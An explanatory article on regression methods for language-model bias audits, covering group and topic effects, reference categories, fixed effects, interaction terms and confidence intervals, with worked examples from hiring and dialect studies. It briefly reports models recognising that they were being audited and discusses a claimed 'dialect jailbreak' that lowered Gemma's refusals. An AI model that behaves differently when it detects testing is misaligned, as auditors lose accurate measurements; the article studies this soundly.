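# Regression in Language-Model Bias Audits: Group Effects, Interaction Terms and Confidence Intervals

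## How a language-model audit produces data for a regression

A language-model audit is an experiment that tests whether a model treats people differently by race, gender, nationality or another group characteristic. The auditor sends the model prompts that are identical except for a cue that signals group membership, and compares the answers. The cue may be a name, a dialect or a plain statement such as "I'm White". Many audits use tens or hundreds of thousands of prompts, and researchers often analyse the answers with regression, a family of statistical methods that estimate how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay fixed.

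The auditor writes a base prompt, inserts a cue, scores the response, and enters the score as one row of a table. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models real job postings with invented candidate profiles, changed only the candidate's name, and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview. Two such postings, each used with two names, would yield four rows. The answers below are invented.

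| Posting | Kind of job | Name on the profile | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clerical | Emily Walsh | yes | 1 |
| 1 | clerical | Lakisha Washington | yes | 1 |
| 2 | sales | Emily Walsh | yes | 1 |
| 2 | sales | Lakisha Washington | no | 0 |

The regression uses only the values recorded in each row. If the model answered yes with reservations for one candidate and yes without any for the other, both rows record the answer as 1.

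### From résumés to prompts

The method predates language models. Since the civil rights movement, researchers have sent pairs of matched testers to seek the same job or home, as Salinas, Haim and Nyarko recount in *What's in a Name?* (2025). But no two people are alike in everything except race, and the testers usually knew the study's purpose. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) by sending résumés instead of people. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four different résumés each, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé in each pair, chosen at random, got a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the White-named applicants and 6.45 percent of the Black-named ones.

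*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment on a far larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with White names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points in a regression that controlled for the applicants' other characteristics, the region and the date.

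The design needed little adaptation for language models. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They rewrote each one as eight synthetic applications, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each model then rated the candidates in 6,408 synthetic applications from 1 to 5.

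### When one decision-maker sees every version

An employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out differences in résumé quality. Kline and colleagues left a day or two between pairs of applications to lower the chance of detection. A language model queried in a fresh session has no access to earlier prompts, so an auditor can give the same model every version of a case.

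Comparing answers to the same application under two names removes a large source of noise, because the application's strength cancels out. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. Of the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 953 produced a yes for the White name alone and 443 for the Black name alone. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

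A model may change its answer when the identical prompt runs again, a complication the résumé experiments did not have in this form. The rate of such changes is the model's noise floor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7 percent of repeats. To deal with this variation, Salinas and colleagues ran every combination of 42 prompt templates and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses. Young and Matthews instead compared patients on the same case and the same sampling seed, the number that starts the model's random draws.

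A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still change its answer when the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1 percent. A count of changed answers is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own. The average gap between groups is less affected because changes in opposite directions cancel, though they may not cancel completely when there are few prompts.

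A model may also detect that it is being audited. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) presented sets of four applications with identical content to five models. When they later showed each model the request it had received and asked about its purpose, the models described 89 percent of these sets as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent of sets that hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality.

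The last difference is that Bertrand and Mullainathan's average describes a labour market, because their 4,870 résumés went to over a thousand employers, whereas the 48,000 rows from GPT-3.5-turbo describe only that model. More rows would make the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo more precise, but they would provide no information about other models. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 3.01 points in the opposite direction, in favour of Black names.

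### The statistical vocabulary

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms.

The outcome is the quantity being compared, here 1 for a callback and 0 for none. The group is the category that the cue conveys. Here, 2,435 résumés had White-sounding names and 2,435 had Black-sounding names. The topic is the subject of the base prompt, and the closest equivalent for a résumé is the kind of job. Résumés with White-sounding women's names received callbacks for 10.46 percent of applications to administrative jobs and 8.37 percent of applications to sales jobs, so the topic effect of sales relative to administration is −2.09 percentage points.

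A coefficient is the number by which a regression multiplies a factor. With one factor, the name, the fitted equation is

callback rate (percent) = 9.65 − 3.20 × Black

where "Black" equals 1 for a Black-sounding name and 0 for a White-sounding one. White names are the reference category, 9.65 is their average, and −3.20 is the coefficient. With two groups and nothing else, the regression only reproduces a subtraction. It starts to earn its keep when several groups, topics and cues vary at once.

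The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from the truth if someone repeated the whole experiment with fresh data. For a difference between two rates it is

√[0.0965 × 0.9035 / 2,435 + 0.0645 × 0.9355 / 2,435] = 0.0078

or 0.78 percentage points. This is a calculation from the published rates, and it treats all 4,870 results as independent, although most employers received four of the résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan report that the gap stays statistically significant when they allow for correlation within employers or within first names.

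A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here the gap of 3.20 points has an interval from 1.7 to 4.7. The 95 percent describes the procedure. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals built this way would contain the true gap.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. The estimate of 3.20 lies 4.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00004. Among women applying for sales jobs, the gap was 1.54 points on only 1,029 résumés. Its p-value was 0.35, so more than a third of experiments of that size would show a gap at least that large by chance alone. Employers in sales may still have treated the names differently, since the interval for this gap, calculated in the same way, runs from −1.7 to 4.8.

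### What the outcome column can hold

A yes-or-no outcome is the easiest to interpret but gives the least detail. A model may be less favorable to one candidate than to another and still answer "yes" for both. For this reason, Salinas and colleagues used dollar amounts and probabilities, such as how much to offer the named seller of a used bicycle.

Ratings keep more detail than yes-or-no decisions. For the same patients, Young and Matthews collected both a pain severity rating from 0 to 10 and a decision on whether to prescribe a strong opioid. They could place every difference in severity within one point of zero. In the first of their two studies, the opioid decisions were so much less informative that Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

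When a rating is later converted into a pass or fail, the choice of threshold can reverse the sign of a group difference. Gaebler and colleagues converted GPT-3.5's ratings of the original applications, before any names were swapped. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When the pass mark was 4, White applicants passed more often. The estimates were imprecise, however.

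In a ranking, the model orders several candidates at once, so moving one candidate up moves another down, and the rows from one list are not independent. Ties can also leave no differences to analyze. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models tied all the applications within each set that differed only in the names, so those sets provided no demographic gap to estimate. The audit also used ratings and yes-or-no decisions, so it measured hiring gaps for Black applicants in three units: 0.047 points on a five-point scale, 0.2 percentage points, and 0.03 places in the ranking. None of these gaps was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

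A person or a program must first turn open-ended text into a number. Auditors often use a classifier, a second model trained to score text for a property such as hostility. The outcome variable then reflects the classifier's errors as well as the audited model's behaviour.

### The running example

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, use both yes-or-no and scored outcomes, and they publish the refusal count for every condition, so readers can check much of the arithmetic by hand. They tested two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, whose parameters anyone can download. The base prompts are 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics from BOLD, a collection of Wikipedia fragments for measuring bias. One is "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of", and the model has to respond in one short sentence.

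Each model received each fragment under six conditions. In three of them, the user states an identity with the words "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this", or the same words with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". The user then asks, in standard English, for a one-sentence response. Two other conditions leave out the identity statement and phrase the request in a dialect, with the fragment unchanged. One uses African American English, with forms such as "I'ma" and "wif", and the other uses Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, with the particle "leh". Haq and Saldías drafted the dialect versions with a language model and checked them against linguistic descriptions.

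The sixth condition appears in the regressions as "White implicit", the White counterpart of the two dialects, but it consists of the bare request in standard English. It has no biography or dialect and does not mention gender, occupation or a need for help. It is also the study's control condition, which affects how any comparison with it can be interpreted.

Six conditions, two models and 2,219 fragments make 26,628 responses. Haq and Saldías scored them on three outcomes:

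- Refusal is 1 if the response contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "please provide", and 0 otherwise.
- Similarity is a BERTScore, which compares the response with the original Wikipedia text by the meaning of the words in context. Where BOLD has several reference texts, the highest score counts.
- The regard gap comes from a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to express negative regard for a person or group. It is the response's score minus the reference text's score. A response at 0.30 against a reference at 0.35 has a regard gap of −0.05, so it is slightly less negative than Wikipedia.

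Haq and Saldías call this last outcome the "Bias Gap". The name can be confusing because "bias gap" usually means a difference between the averages of two groups, whereas a single response can have a regard gap.

Qwen produced no refusals at all, so the refusal data come from Gemma alone, with 2,201 responses in each condition.

| Condition | Refusals out of 2,201 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black, stated | 637 | 28.9% |
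| White, stated | 455 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean, stated | 414 | 18.8% |
| African American English | 119 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| Singlish | 18 | 0.8% |

The prompts in the first three rows differ by only one word. The "Black" version had 182 more refusals than the "White" version, a bias gap of 8.3 percentage points. The prompts in the last three rows differ from those in the first three in several ways, and they differ from one another in more than the group they are meant to convey.

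"Refusal" is a misleading label for most of these responses. Of the 1,743 in the table, 1,705 were requests for clarification or similar evasions, typically asking the user for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. Asking for the rest is understandable, since the base prompts are unfinished sentences. Haq and Saldías count it as a refusal because the user leaves without the requested sentence. They also point out that the same fragments appear in every condition, so their incompleteness cannot by itself explain why the rates differ. That argument seems right, but it supports a claim about how often Gemma failed to complete the task and provides little evidence about how often it judged a request to be unsafe. The outright refusals even show the opposite pattern, with 15 for the stated White identity and 7 for the stated Black one, although these numbers are too small to support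 a firm conclusion.

Haq and Saldías did not score the responses flagged as refusals for similarity or regard, so the regressions for those two outcomes use fewer rows. The two models together supply 26,412 rows, or 2,201 per condition. Removing the 1,743 refusals leaves 24,669, the number of rows in the similarity and regard regressions.

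## The additive model: one effect per group, one per topic

The simplest regression for an audit with several groups and topics gives each group one effect and each topic one effect, and adds them:

y = b₀ + group effect + topic effect + error

Here y is the score of one response, b₀ is a starting level, and the error is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. A regression cannot multiply a number by the word "politics", so the analyst recodes each category as a dummy variable, a column that equals 1 for rows in that category and 0 for all others. With two groups and two topics, the equation becomes

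y = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Politics + error

A row with 0 in both columns represents a White name on a gender prompt, so White names and gender prompts don't need their own columns. The predicted outcome for those rows is b₀.

Suppose an auditor sends 100 prompts about gender and 100 about politics, each once with a White name and once with a Black name. The refusal rates below are invented.

| Topic | White name | Black name | Gap (points) |
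|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| Politics | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| Average | 20% | 27% | 7 |

Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard fitting method, picks the coefficients that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For these data it gives

refusal rate (percent) = 7.5 + 7 × Black + 25 × Politics

The group coefficient of 7 is the average for Black names minus the average for White names, 27 − 20. The topic coefficient of 25 is the average for politics minus the average for gender, 36 − 11. The coefficients equal these simple differences because the design is balanced. Each name appears on the same 200 prompts, so topic cannot account for any of the difference between names. The intercept of 7.5 is the predicted refusal rate, in percent, for White names on gender prompts, but the observed rate is 10 percent. The two differ because the model has only three coefficients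 and can match all four observed rates only if the gap between names is the same in both topics.

### An early example

In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues fitted a regression of this kind to the hiring ratings of eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Gender took the place of topic:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × Female + b₂ × Asian + b₃ × Black + b₄ × Hispanic + error

The data include all eight versions of each of the 801 applications, so b₁ is the average rating of the 3,204 female versions minus the average of the 3,204 male versions, and b₃ is the difference in average rating between the 1,602 Black versions and the 1,602 White ones. Each version also listed one of three Texas universities, which Gaebler and colleagues drew at random without regard to race or gender, so the choice of university adds some noise but no systematic gap between groups.

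They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the ratings and published the results in a chart whose axis runs from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The models rated women somewhat higher than men. They generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates higher than White candidates, though the two Mistral models had smaller race gaps. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, describes the models as "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the estimates are mainly of historical interest. The equation assumes that the race gap is the same for women and men, so its coefficients could not reveal a penalty that applied only to Black men.

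### What the reference category does

A factor with six categories needs five dummy variables. A sixth would add no information, since a row with 0 in all five columns must belong to the remaining category. That category is the reference, and each coefficient for the factor estimates how another category differs from it.

Haq and Saldías's published refusal counts for Gemma show how much the choice of reference can matter. The table gives the coefficients of a linear regression of refusal on condition, calculated from those counts with two different references. Adding topic to the regression would not change the coefficients, because all six conditions use the same fragments.

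| Condition | Refusal rate | Coefficient if stated White is the reference | Coefficient if the bare request is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, stated | 28.9% | +8.3 | +24.4 |
| White, stated | 20.7% | reference | +16.1 |
| Singaporean, stated | 18.8% | −1.9 | +14.3 |
| African American English | 5.4% | −15.3 | +0.9 |
| Standard English, no biography | 4.5% | −16.1 | reference |
| Singlish | 0.8% | −19.9 | −3.7 |

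The intercept is 20.7 in one version and 4.5 in the other, and every coefficient for condition differs too, but both versions give the same predictions. For African American English, 20.7 − 15.3 and 4.5 + 0.9 both give 5.4 percent. The gap between the stated Black and stated White identities is 8.3 points in both versions, though finding it in the last column requires subtracting 16.1 from 24.4. Coefficients for other factors, such as topic, would stay the same.

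Changing the reference changes the p-values as well as the coefficients, because each p-value tests a difference from the reference. An asterisk beside "African American English" therefore means little unless the reader knows the reference. The dialect is associated with far fewer refusals than a stated White identity and slightly more than the bare request in standard English. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect lets users avoid refusals. For African American English, that description fits the comparison with stated identities but not the one with the bare request.

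### Prompt fixed effects

Some prompts draw a refusal or a low rating whoever appears to be asking. An analyst can allow for this by giving each prompt its own intercept, known as a prompt fixed effect:

y = prompt's own intercept + group effect + error

Suppose a model gives one application a score of 2 under a White name and 3 under a Black name, and gives a much stronger application scores of 4 and 5, respectively. The two intercepts account for the difference in strength, and the group effect is the average of the two within-application differences, 1 point. When every prompt has two versions, subtracting one version's score from the other's cancels the intercept, so the regression gives the same answer as averaging the paired differences.

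In a balanced audit, the group coefficients are the same with or without prompt fixed effects. The fixed effects do affect the standard errors, and they also affect the coefficients when some versions of a prompt are missing. A prompt that appears with only one group contributes nothing to the comparison between groups.

Prompts on which the groups receive the same answer add a difference of zero, so leaving them out inflates the gap. Haq and Saldías repeated their comparison on 706 fragments that Gemma refused under some conditions but not others, to confirm that differences between prompts did not explain the penalty for the stated Black identity. The full design had already ruled that out, but the selection changes the size of the gap. Fragments with the same result in all six conditions add equally to every group's count, so the whole excess of 182 refusals comes from the mixed fragments.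 If the 4,248 responses in this subset divide evenly among the six conditions, the gap is 182 out of 708, or 25.7 percentage points, compared with 8.3 across all fragments. Only the 8.3-point gap describes the full set of prompts that Haq and Saldías chose to study.

Prompt fixed effects also absorb every characteristic that stays constant within a prompt, including its topic, so a regression that gives each prompt its own intercept cannot also estimate a coefficient for "politics". *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a résumé audit of employers, similarly gives each job advertisement its own intercept. Its regression can still estimate whether the callback gap between groups varies with the text of the advertisement, but not whether a given kind of job has more callbacks overall.

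### Why a topic effect is a different kind of estimate

The auditor assigns the cue and holds the rest of the prompt fixed, so a group effect is a difference between two versions of the same prompt. A topic effect is a difference between separate sets of prompts, so it includes the effect of the topic and of anything else that differs between the sets, such as length, difficulty or how the sentences break off.

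Haq and Saldías estimated that, when users stated an identity, political fragments raised the probability of refusal by 8.2 percentage points relative to fragments about gender. They interpret this as a stronger safety defense on a sensitive subject. But Gemma's refusals were mostly requests for clarification, and some fragments, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", are hard to finish. If the political fragments stop at more awkward points than the gender fragments, Gemma would produce more of these requests even if the political subject had no effect. An auditor cannot separate these explanations using the published estimates, but could do so by writing the same sentence frames for every topic, or at least by matching fragments on length and completeness.

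A topic effect also depends on how the auditor samples within the topic. Haq and Saldías aimed for 600 fragments per topic and divided that target equally among sub-categories, using every fragment from any sub-category too small to fill its share. A different quota would change the average for politics, and therefore the topic effect, even if Gemma's response to each fragment stayed the same.

### Outcomes measured against a baseline

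The regard gap uses a Wikipedia text's score as its baseline. If every version of a prompt has the same baseline r, a comparison between groups is unaffected:

(score for Black − r) − (score for White − r) = score for Black − score for White

Baselines do not cancel in comparisons between topics, because they differ by topic. As an invented example, suppose the average negative-regard score is 0.10 for responses about gender and 0.30 for responses about politics, while the Wikipedia reference texts average 0.12 and 0.39. On the raw scores, the topic effect of politics relative to gender is +0.20. The regard gaps, which are the response averages minus the reference averages, are −0.02 and −0.09, so the topic effect on the regard gap is −0.07. The political responses are more negative than the gender responses but further below their baseline.

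Haq and Saldías fitted an additive regression to the regard gap and found coefficients of −0.05 for politics and −0.06 for religion, relative to gender. They attribute these negative estimates to sanitized answers. That is possible, but a model that gave the same bland answer to every fragment would also produce a negative effect for whichever topic had the more negative reference texts.

For users who stated an identity, Haq and Saldías report effects of −0.005 for Black and −0.008 for Singaporean. The reference category is the stated White identity, so these estimates show only that the responses were slightly less negative than those to White users. Haq and Saldías take them to mean that the responses were less negative than Wikipedia, but that depends on the predicted regard gap, which also includes the intercept and the topic effect.

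The cancellation between groups may also be incomplete in this data set. Some fragments have several reference texts, and Haq and Saldías picked the one most similar to each response. Two versions of a prompt could therefore have different baselines. If one response were matched to a text that scored 0.30 and another to a text that scored 0.40, their regard gaps would differ by 0.10 even if the responses were equally negative. That is more than ten times the reported difference between stated identities. Haq and Saldías do not report how often the chosen text changed between versions, so the size of this problem is unknown.

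### When the gap differs between topics

The additive model assumes that the gap between groups is the same in every topic. In the invented refusal table it was 2 points for gender and 12 for politics, yet the regression still returned a single number. When every prompt appears with both names, that number is the average of the topic gaps, weighted by each topic's share of the prompts. Two auditors who test the same model with different mixes of topics will therefore disagree:

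| Mix of 200 prompts | Calculation | Group coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 160 gender, 40 politics | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 | 4 points |
| 40 gender, 160 politics | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 | 10 points |

The coefficient depends on the mix of prompts, so neither auditor has made a mistake, and more prompts in the same proportions would not bring their estimates together. The coefficient is most useful when the mix resembles the use the auditor cares about. Equal quotas per topic are convenient but rarely match what people ask a model in practice.

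The average can also hide gaps in opposite directions. In Haq and Saldías's additive regression of the regard gap, the coefficient for Singaporean is 0.00 to two decimal places. Their more detailed model gives −0.008 when the user states the identity and +0.016 when Singlish conveys it. The additive coefficient combines both kinds of cue, so the two estimates largely cancel.

Audits of similar models may disagree partly because they use different mixes of prompts. GPT-3.5 favored minority candidates when Gaebler and colleagues tested teaching jobs, but it favored White names when Gao and colleagues tested entry-level jobs at large companies. The two audits also used different names and answer formats, so they don't show that the kind of job caused the disagreement.

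### When the groups see different prompts

Balance keeps differences between prompts out of the group effect. Without it, an audit can show a gap between groups even when the model treats them equally.

Vohra and Ravikiran found this error in their own work. In a side experiment on hiring, they reworded the rating instruction to test whether the wording affected the gap between Black and White names. Their schedule for assigning names had a common factor with the number of applications, so each application appeared with only some of the names. Black names ended up on weaker applications. Under the original instruction, those applications were rated 2.96 on average, compared with 3.39 for those with White names.

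With the first rewording, the averages were 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names, a difference of −0.42 points. The difference was already −0.43 before the wording changed. Vohra and Ravikiran report the apparent gap as −0.32, which matches −0.42 points divided by the standard deviation of 1.33. The gap fell to −0.01 when they estimated the effect of the new wording on shared applications. They then reassigned the names so that every application had an equal quota from each group, and the estimate was +0.01.

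Topic or prompt intercepts can correct for this kind of imbalance, but they change how much each topic counts. In the invented refusal example, suppose each topic has 200 rows. Half of the gender rows have Black names, but only 40 of the political rows do. The overall refusal rate is now 20.6 percent for Black names and 22.3 percent for White names, so Black names appear to have an advantage even though they have more refusals in both topics. An additive regression with a topic term restores the correct sign. Its group coefficient follows a formula from Angrist (1998), which *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018) restates:

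weight of a topic = number of rows × share Black × share White

The weights are 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 for gender and 200 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 for politics. The coefficient is (50 × 2 + 32 × 12) / 82 = 5.9 points, while the simple average of the two gaps is 7, even though both topics have the same number of rows. As *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) explains, this kind of regression gives more weight to the categories in which group membership varies most, and the result can be far from the average effect if the gaps differ widely. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) shows that the weighting follows from arithmetic alone, without assumptions about how the data arose. The distortion disappears when each group's share is the same in every topic.

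With three or more groups, an additive regression can attribute one group's gap to another. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) gives the general result. In an invented example, two topics have 100 rows each. The first has 60 White, 20 Black and 20 Singaporean cues, and the second has 20 White, 60 Black and 20 Singaporean cues. Black and White cues always have the same refusal rate. Singaporean cues raise the refusal rate by 20 points, but only in the second topic.

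An additive regression on these data gives a Singaporean effect of +8.75 points and a Black effect of −2.5 points, although the true gap between Black and White is zero in both topics. The single Singaporean effect is too small for the second topic, so the regression partly compensates by raising that topic's effect, which applies to every group. Most Black cues are in the second topic, so their refusal rate looks low compared with the raised level.

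A fully crossed audit avoids both problems as long as every response stays in the data. Haq and Saldías's refusal data include every response. Their similarity and regard regressions exclude refusals, which removes 637 rows for the stated Black identity but only 18 for Singlish, so the groups no longer cover exactly the same fragments. The missing rows are 6.6 percent of the total, so the effect on the weights is probably small, but the coefficients are no longer simple differences between the group averages.

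## Interaction terms: testing whether a gap changes with topic or cue

An interaction term lets the gap between groups differ from one topic to another. To create one, the analyst multiplies two dummy variables and gives the product its own coefficient:

y = b₀ + b₁ × Black + b₂ × Politics + b₃ × (Black × Politics) + error

The product is 1 only for a Black name on a political prompt. For the invented refusal rates on gender and political prompts, 10 and 30 percent for White names and 12 and 42 percent for Black names, least squares now gives

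refusal rate (percent) = 10 + 2 × Black + 20 × Politics + 10 × (Black × Politics)

With four coefficients, the equation matches all four rates exactly. The interaction of 10 points is a difference in differences, the 12-point gap in politics minus the 2-point gap in gender. It is also the difference between the two topic effects, 30 points for Black names and 20 for White names. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, define the interaction between two factors this way, and the two subtractions always give the same number. The result can therefore be described equally well as a racial gap that widens in politics or as a topic effect that is stronger for Black names.

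### The "main effect" is no longer an average

The coefficient on "Black" was 7 in the additive model and is 2 here, although the data are the same. Because this model includes a product term, the coefficient is the gap when "Politics" equals 0, so it describes only gender prompts. Analysts often call it the main effect of the group, which wrongly suggests an average.

People sometimes misread interaction terms. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explained (2023) describes a study of learning from safety failures in hospitals. The coefficient for leadership was about +1, and its interaction with large hospitals was about −1. According to the comment, the study concluded that leadership matters, and matters more in small hospitals, but the estimates implied an effect of about 1 in small hospitals and about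 zero in large ones.

Haq and Saldías's regressions of the regard gap contain a similar trap. One column, "Implicit", is 1 for the two dialects and the bare request, and 0 when the user states an identity. Its coefficient is +0.02 in the additive model, with three asterisks. In the model with interactions between every pair of factors, it is 0.00 with no asterisk. The effect has not gone away. The second coefficient applies only to the White reference group on gender prompts, and the effect in other groups and topics also depends on the interactions: 0.01 for Black, 0.02 for Singaporean, 0.03 for politics, 0.01 for race and 0.02 for religion. Averaging over the three groups and four topics, with equal weights, gives

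0.00 + (0 + 0.01 + 0.02) / 3 + (0 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02) / 4 = 0.025

which is close to the additive estimate, given how heavily the published coefficients are rounded.

An analyst can also recover the average by recoding the columns. If each factor takes the values −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1, a zero on "Politics" lies halfway between the topics, and the invented data give

refusal rate (percent) = 23.5 + 7 × Black + 25 × Politics + 10 × (Black × Politics)

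The group coefficient is the average gap again, and the interaction is still 10. This is a form of sum-to-zero coding. Some software uses −1 and +1, which halves the main effects and divides the interaction by four, to 2.5. The predictions and the interaction's p-value don't change, but a reader who doesn't know the coding could mistake 2.5 for the change in the gap.

The weights don't have to be equal. Zhao and Ding show that subtracting a constant from a 0/1 column changes the value of that column at which the other variable's main effect is estimated. Subtracting 0.2 from "Politics" gives a group coefficient of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 points, the average gap when a fifth of the prompts are political. The analyst can also compute this sum after fitting the model, as a contrast (a weighted combination of coefficients). The contrast is usually safer because the weights are visible.

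Schad, Vasishth and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* that, with three or more groups, sum coding compares each group with the average of all groups. Gemma's refusal rate averages 22.8 percent across the three stated identities, so the coefficient for Black would be +6.1 points, although the gap between Black and White is 8.3 points. An auditor who wants an average gap from White should therefore use sum coding for the topics but keep 0/1 columns for the groups.

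Schad and colleagues also point out that R, a widely used statistics program, takes the alphabetically first category as the reference unless the analyst chooses another. If the topics are gender, politics, race and religion, the default reference is gender. A "main effect of race" may therefore describe only the gender prompts.

### A difference in differences from the refusal counts

The same subtraction works for cues. Gemma's refusal counts give one gap from the White condition when the user states an identity and another when the prompt contains a dialect. The table shows both gaps and the change between them in percentage points. The 95 percent intervals, calculated from the published counts, assume that all responses are independent, although the same 2,201 fragments appear in every condition.

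| | Black minus White | Singaporean minus White |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | +8.3 (5.7 to 10.8) | −1.9 (−4.2 to 0.5) |
| Dialect condition | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.1) | −3.7 (−4.7 to −2.8) |
| Change in the gap | −7.4 (−10.3 to −4.6) | −1.9 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

For the Black conditions, the change is (119 − 100) − (637 − 455) = −163 refusals out of 2,201. Its standard error combines those of the two gaps, √(1.296² + 0.655²) = 1.452 points. The interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so the gap from White depends on the condition. For the Singaporean conditions, the counts are compatible with a moderate fall in the gap or with no change. This conclusion applies only to percentage points, since the change is much larger as a ratio of odds.

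### The reference condition has no dialect

Written as a regression, the six refusal rates are

refusal rate (percent) = 20.7 + 8.3 × Black − 1.9 × Singaporean − 16.1 × Implicit − 7.4 × (Black × Implicit) − 1.9 × (Singaporean × Implicit)

The largest coefficient apart from the intercept is −16.1, on "Implicit". It comes entirely from the two White conditions, the stated identity and the bare request, neither of which contains any dialect. Haq and Saldías fitted a logistic version of this model that includes topic, and they cite the corresponding coefficient when they write that "utilizing an implicit dialect effectively neutralized this penalty". In their model, that coefficient is the effect of removing the biography for White users on gender prompts.

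The two other groups show the same large fall. Refusals drop by 23.5 points between the stated Black identity and African American English, but 16.1 points of that drop also occur in the White conditions, where the only change is the removal of the biography. The remaining 7.4 points are the change in the gap. This change does not measure the dialect's effect either, because it mostly reflects the loss of the 8.3-point difference between saying "Black" and saying "White", which cannot arise when a request states no race.

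Setting out the conditions by dialect and biography shows which comparisons the data allow. The entries are refusal rates in percent.

| | No biography | White | Black | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 4.5 | 20.7 | 28.9 | 18.8 |
| African American English | 5.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Singlish | 0.8 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The first column tests dialect most directly. It shows a change of +0.9 points for African American English, with an interval that includes zero, and −3.7 points for Singlish.

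Haq and Saldías are right that the gap between the Black and White conditions almost disappears when nobody states an identity, and that both dialects produce far fewer refusals than a stated identity does, which fits their hypothesis that Gemma responds to explicit labels more than to linguistic signals. Their stronger claim of a "dialect jailbreak" does not hold for African American English when the bare request is the reference, but it has some support for Singlish, where refusals fall from 100 to 18. However, they tested only one Singlish wording, which also asks for help and calls the response an "answer", and most of the refusals it avoided were requests for clarification.

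Similarity to the Wikipedia text follows the same pattern. According to the abstract, dialect cues produce greater similarity than standard English prompts. Measured against the bare request, the estimate is +0.007 for Singlish but −0.003 for African American English. For African American English, the claim holds only in comparison with prompts that state an identity, which is how Haq and Saldías word it elsewhere in the article.

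No prompt has both the biography and the dialect, so the design can't test whether a disparity comes from their interaction, although they write that it can. Adding the missing combinations would test the jailbreak hypothesis directly. If African American English disables a filter that the biography triggers, a user who says "I'm Black" in that dialect should have a refusal rate well below 28.9 percent. If the biography alone drives refusals, the rate should stay about the same. A biography that mentions the job but no race would also separate the effect of naming a race from that of the rest of the sentence.

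*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also uses the standard English prompt with no cue as the White counterpart of the dialect cue. In eight of the audit's nine combinations of task and model, the direction of the Black–White difference reverses between cues. Such reversals are a good reason to use several cues. But names and earlier dialogue tended to produce differences close to zero, where a little noise can flip the sign, so a count of reversals is weaker evidence than a test of the group-by-cue interaction.

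### "Significant here, not significant there"

Suppose an audit finds a significant gap on political prompts and no significant gap on gender prompts. These results don't show that the model's bias is specific to politics. As *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) explains, each p-value comes from comparing one gap with zero, so neither tests whether the two gaps differ.

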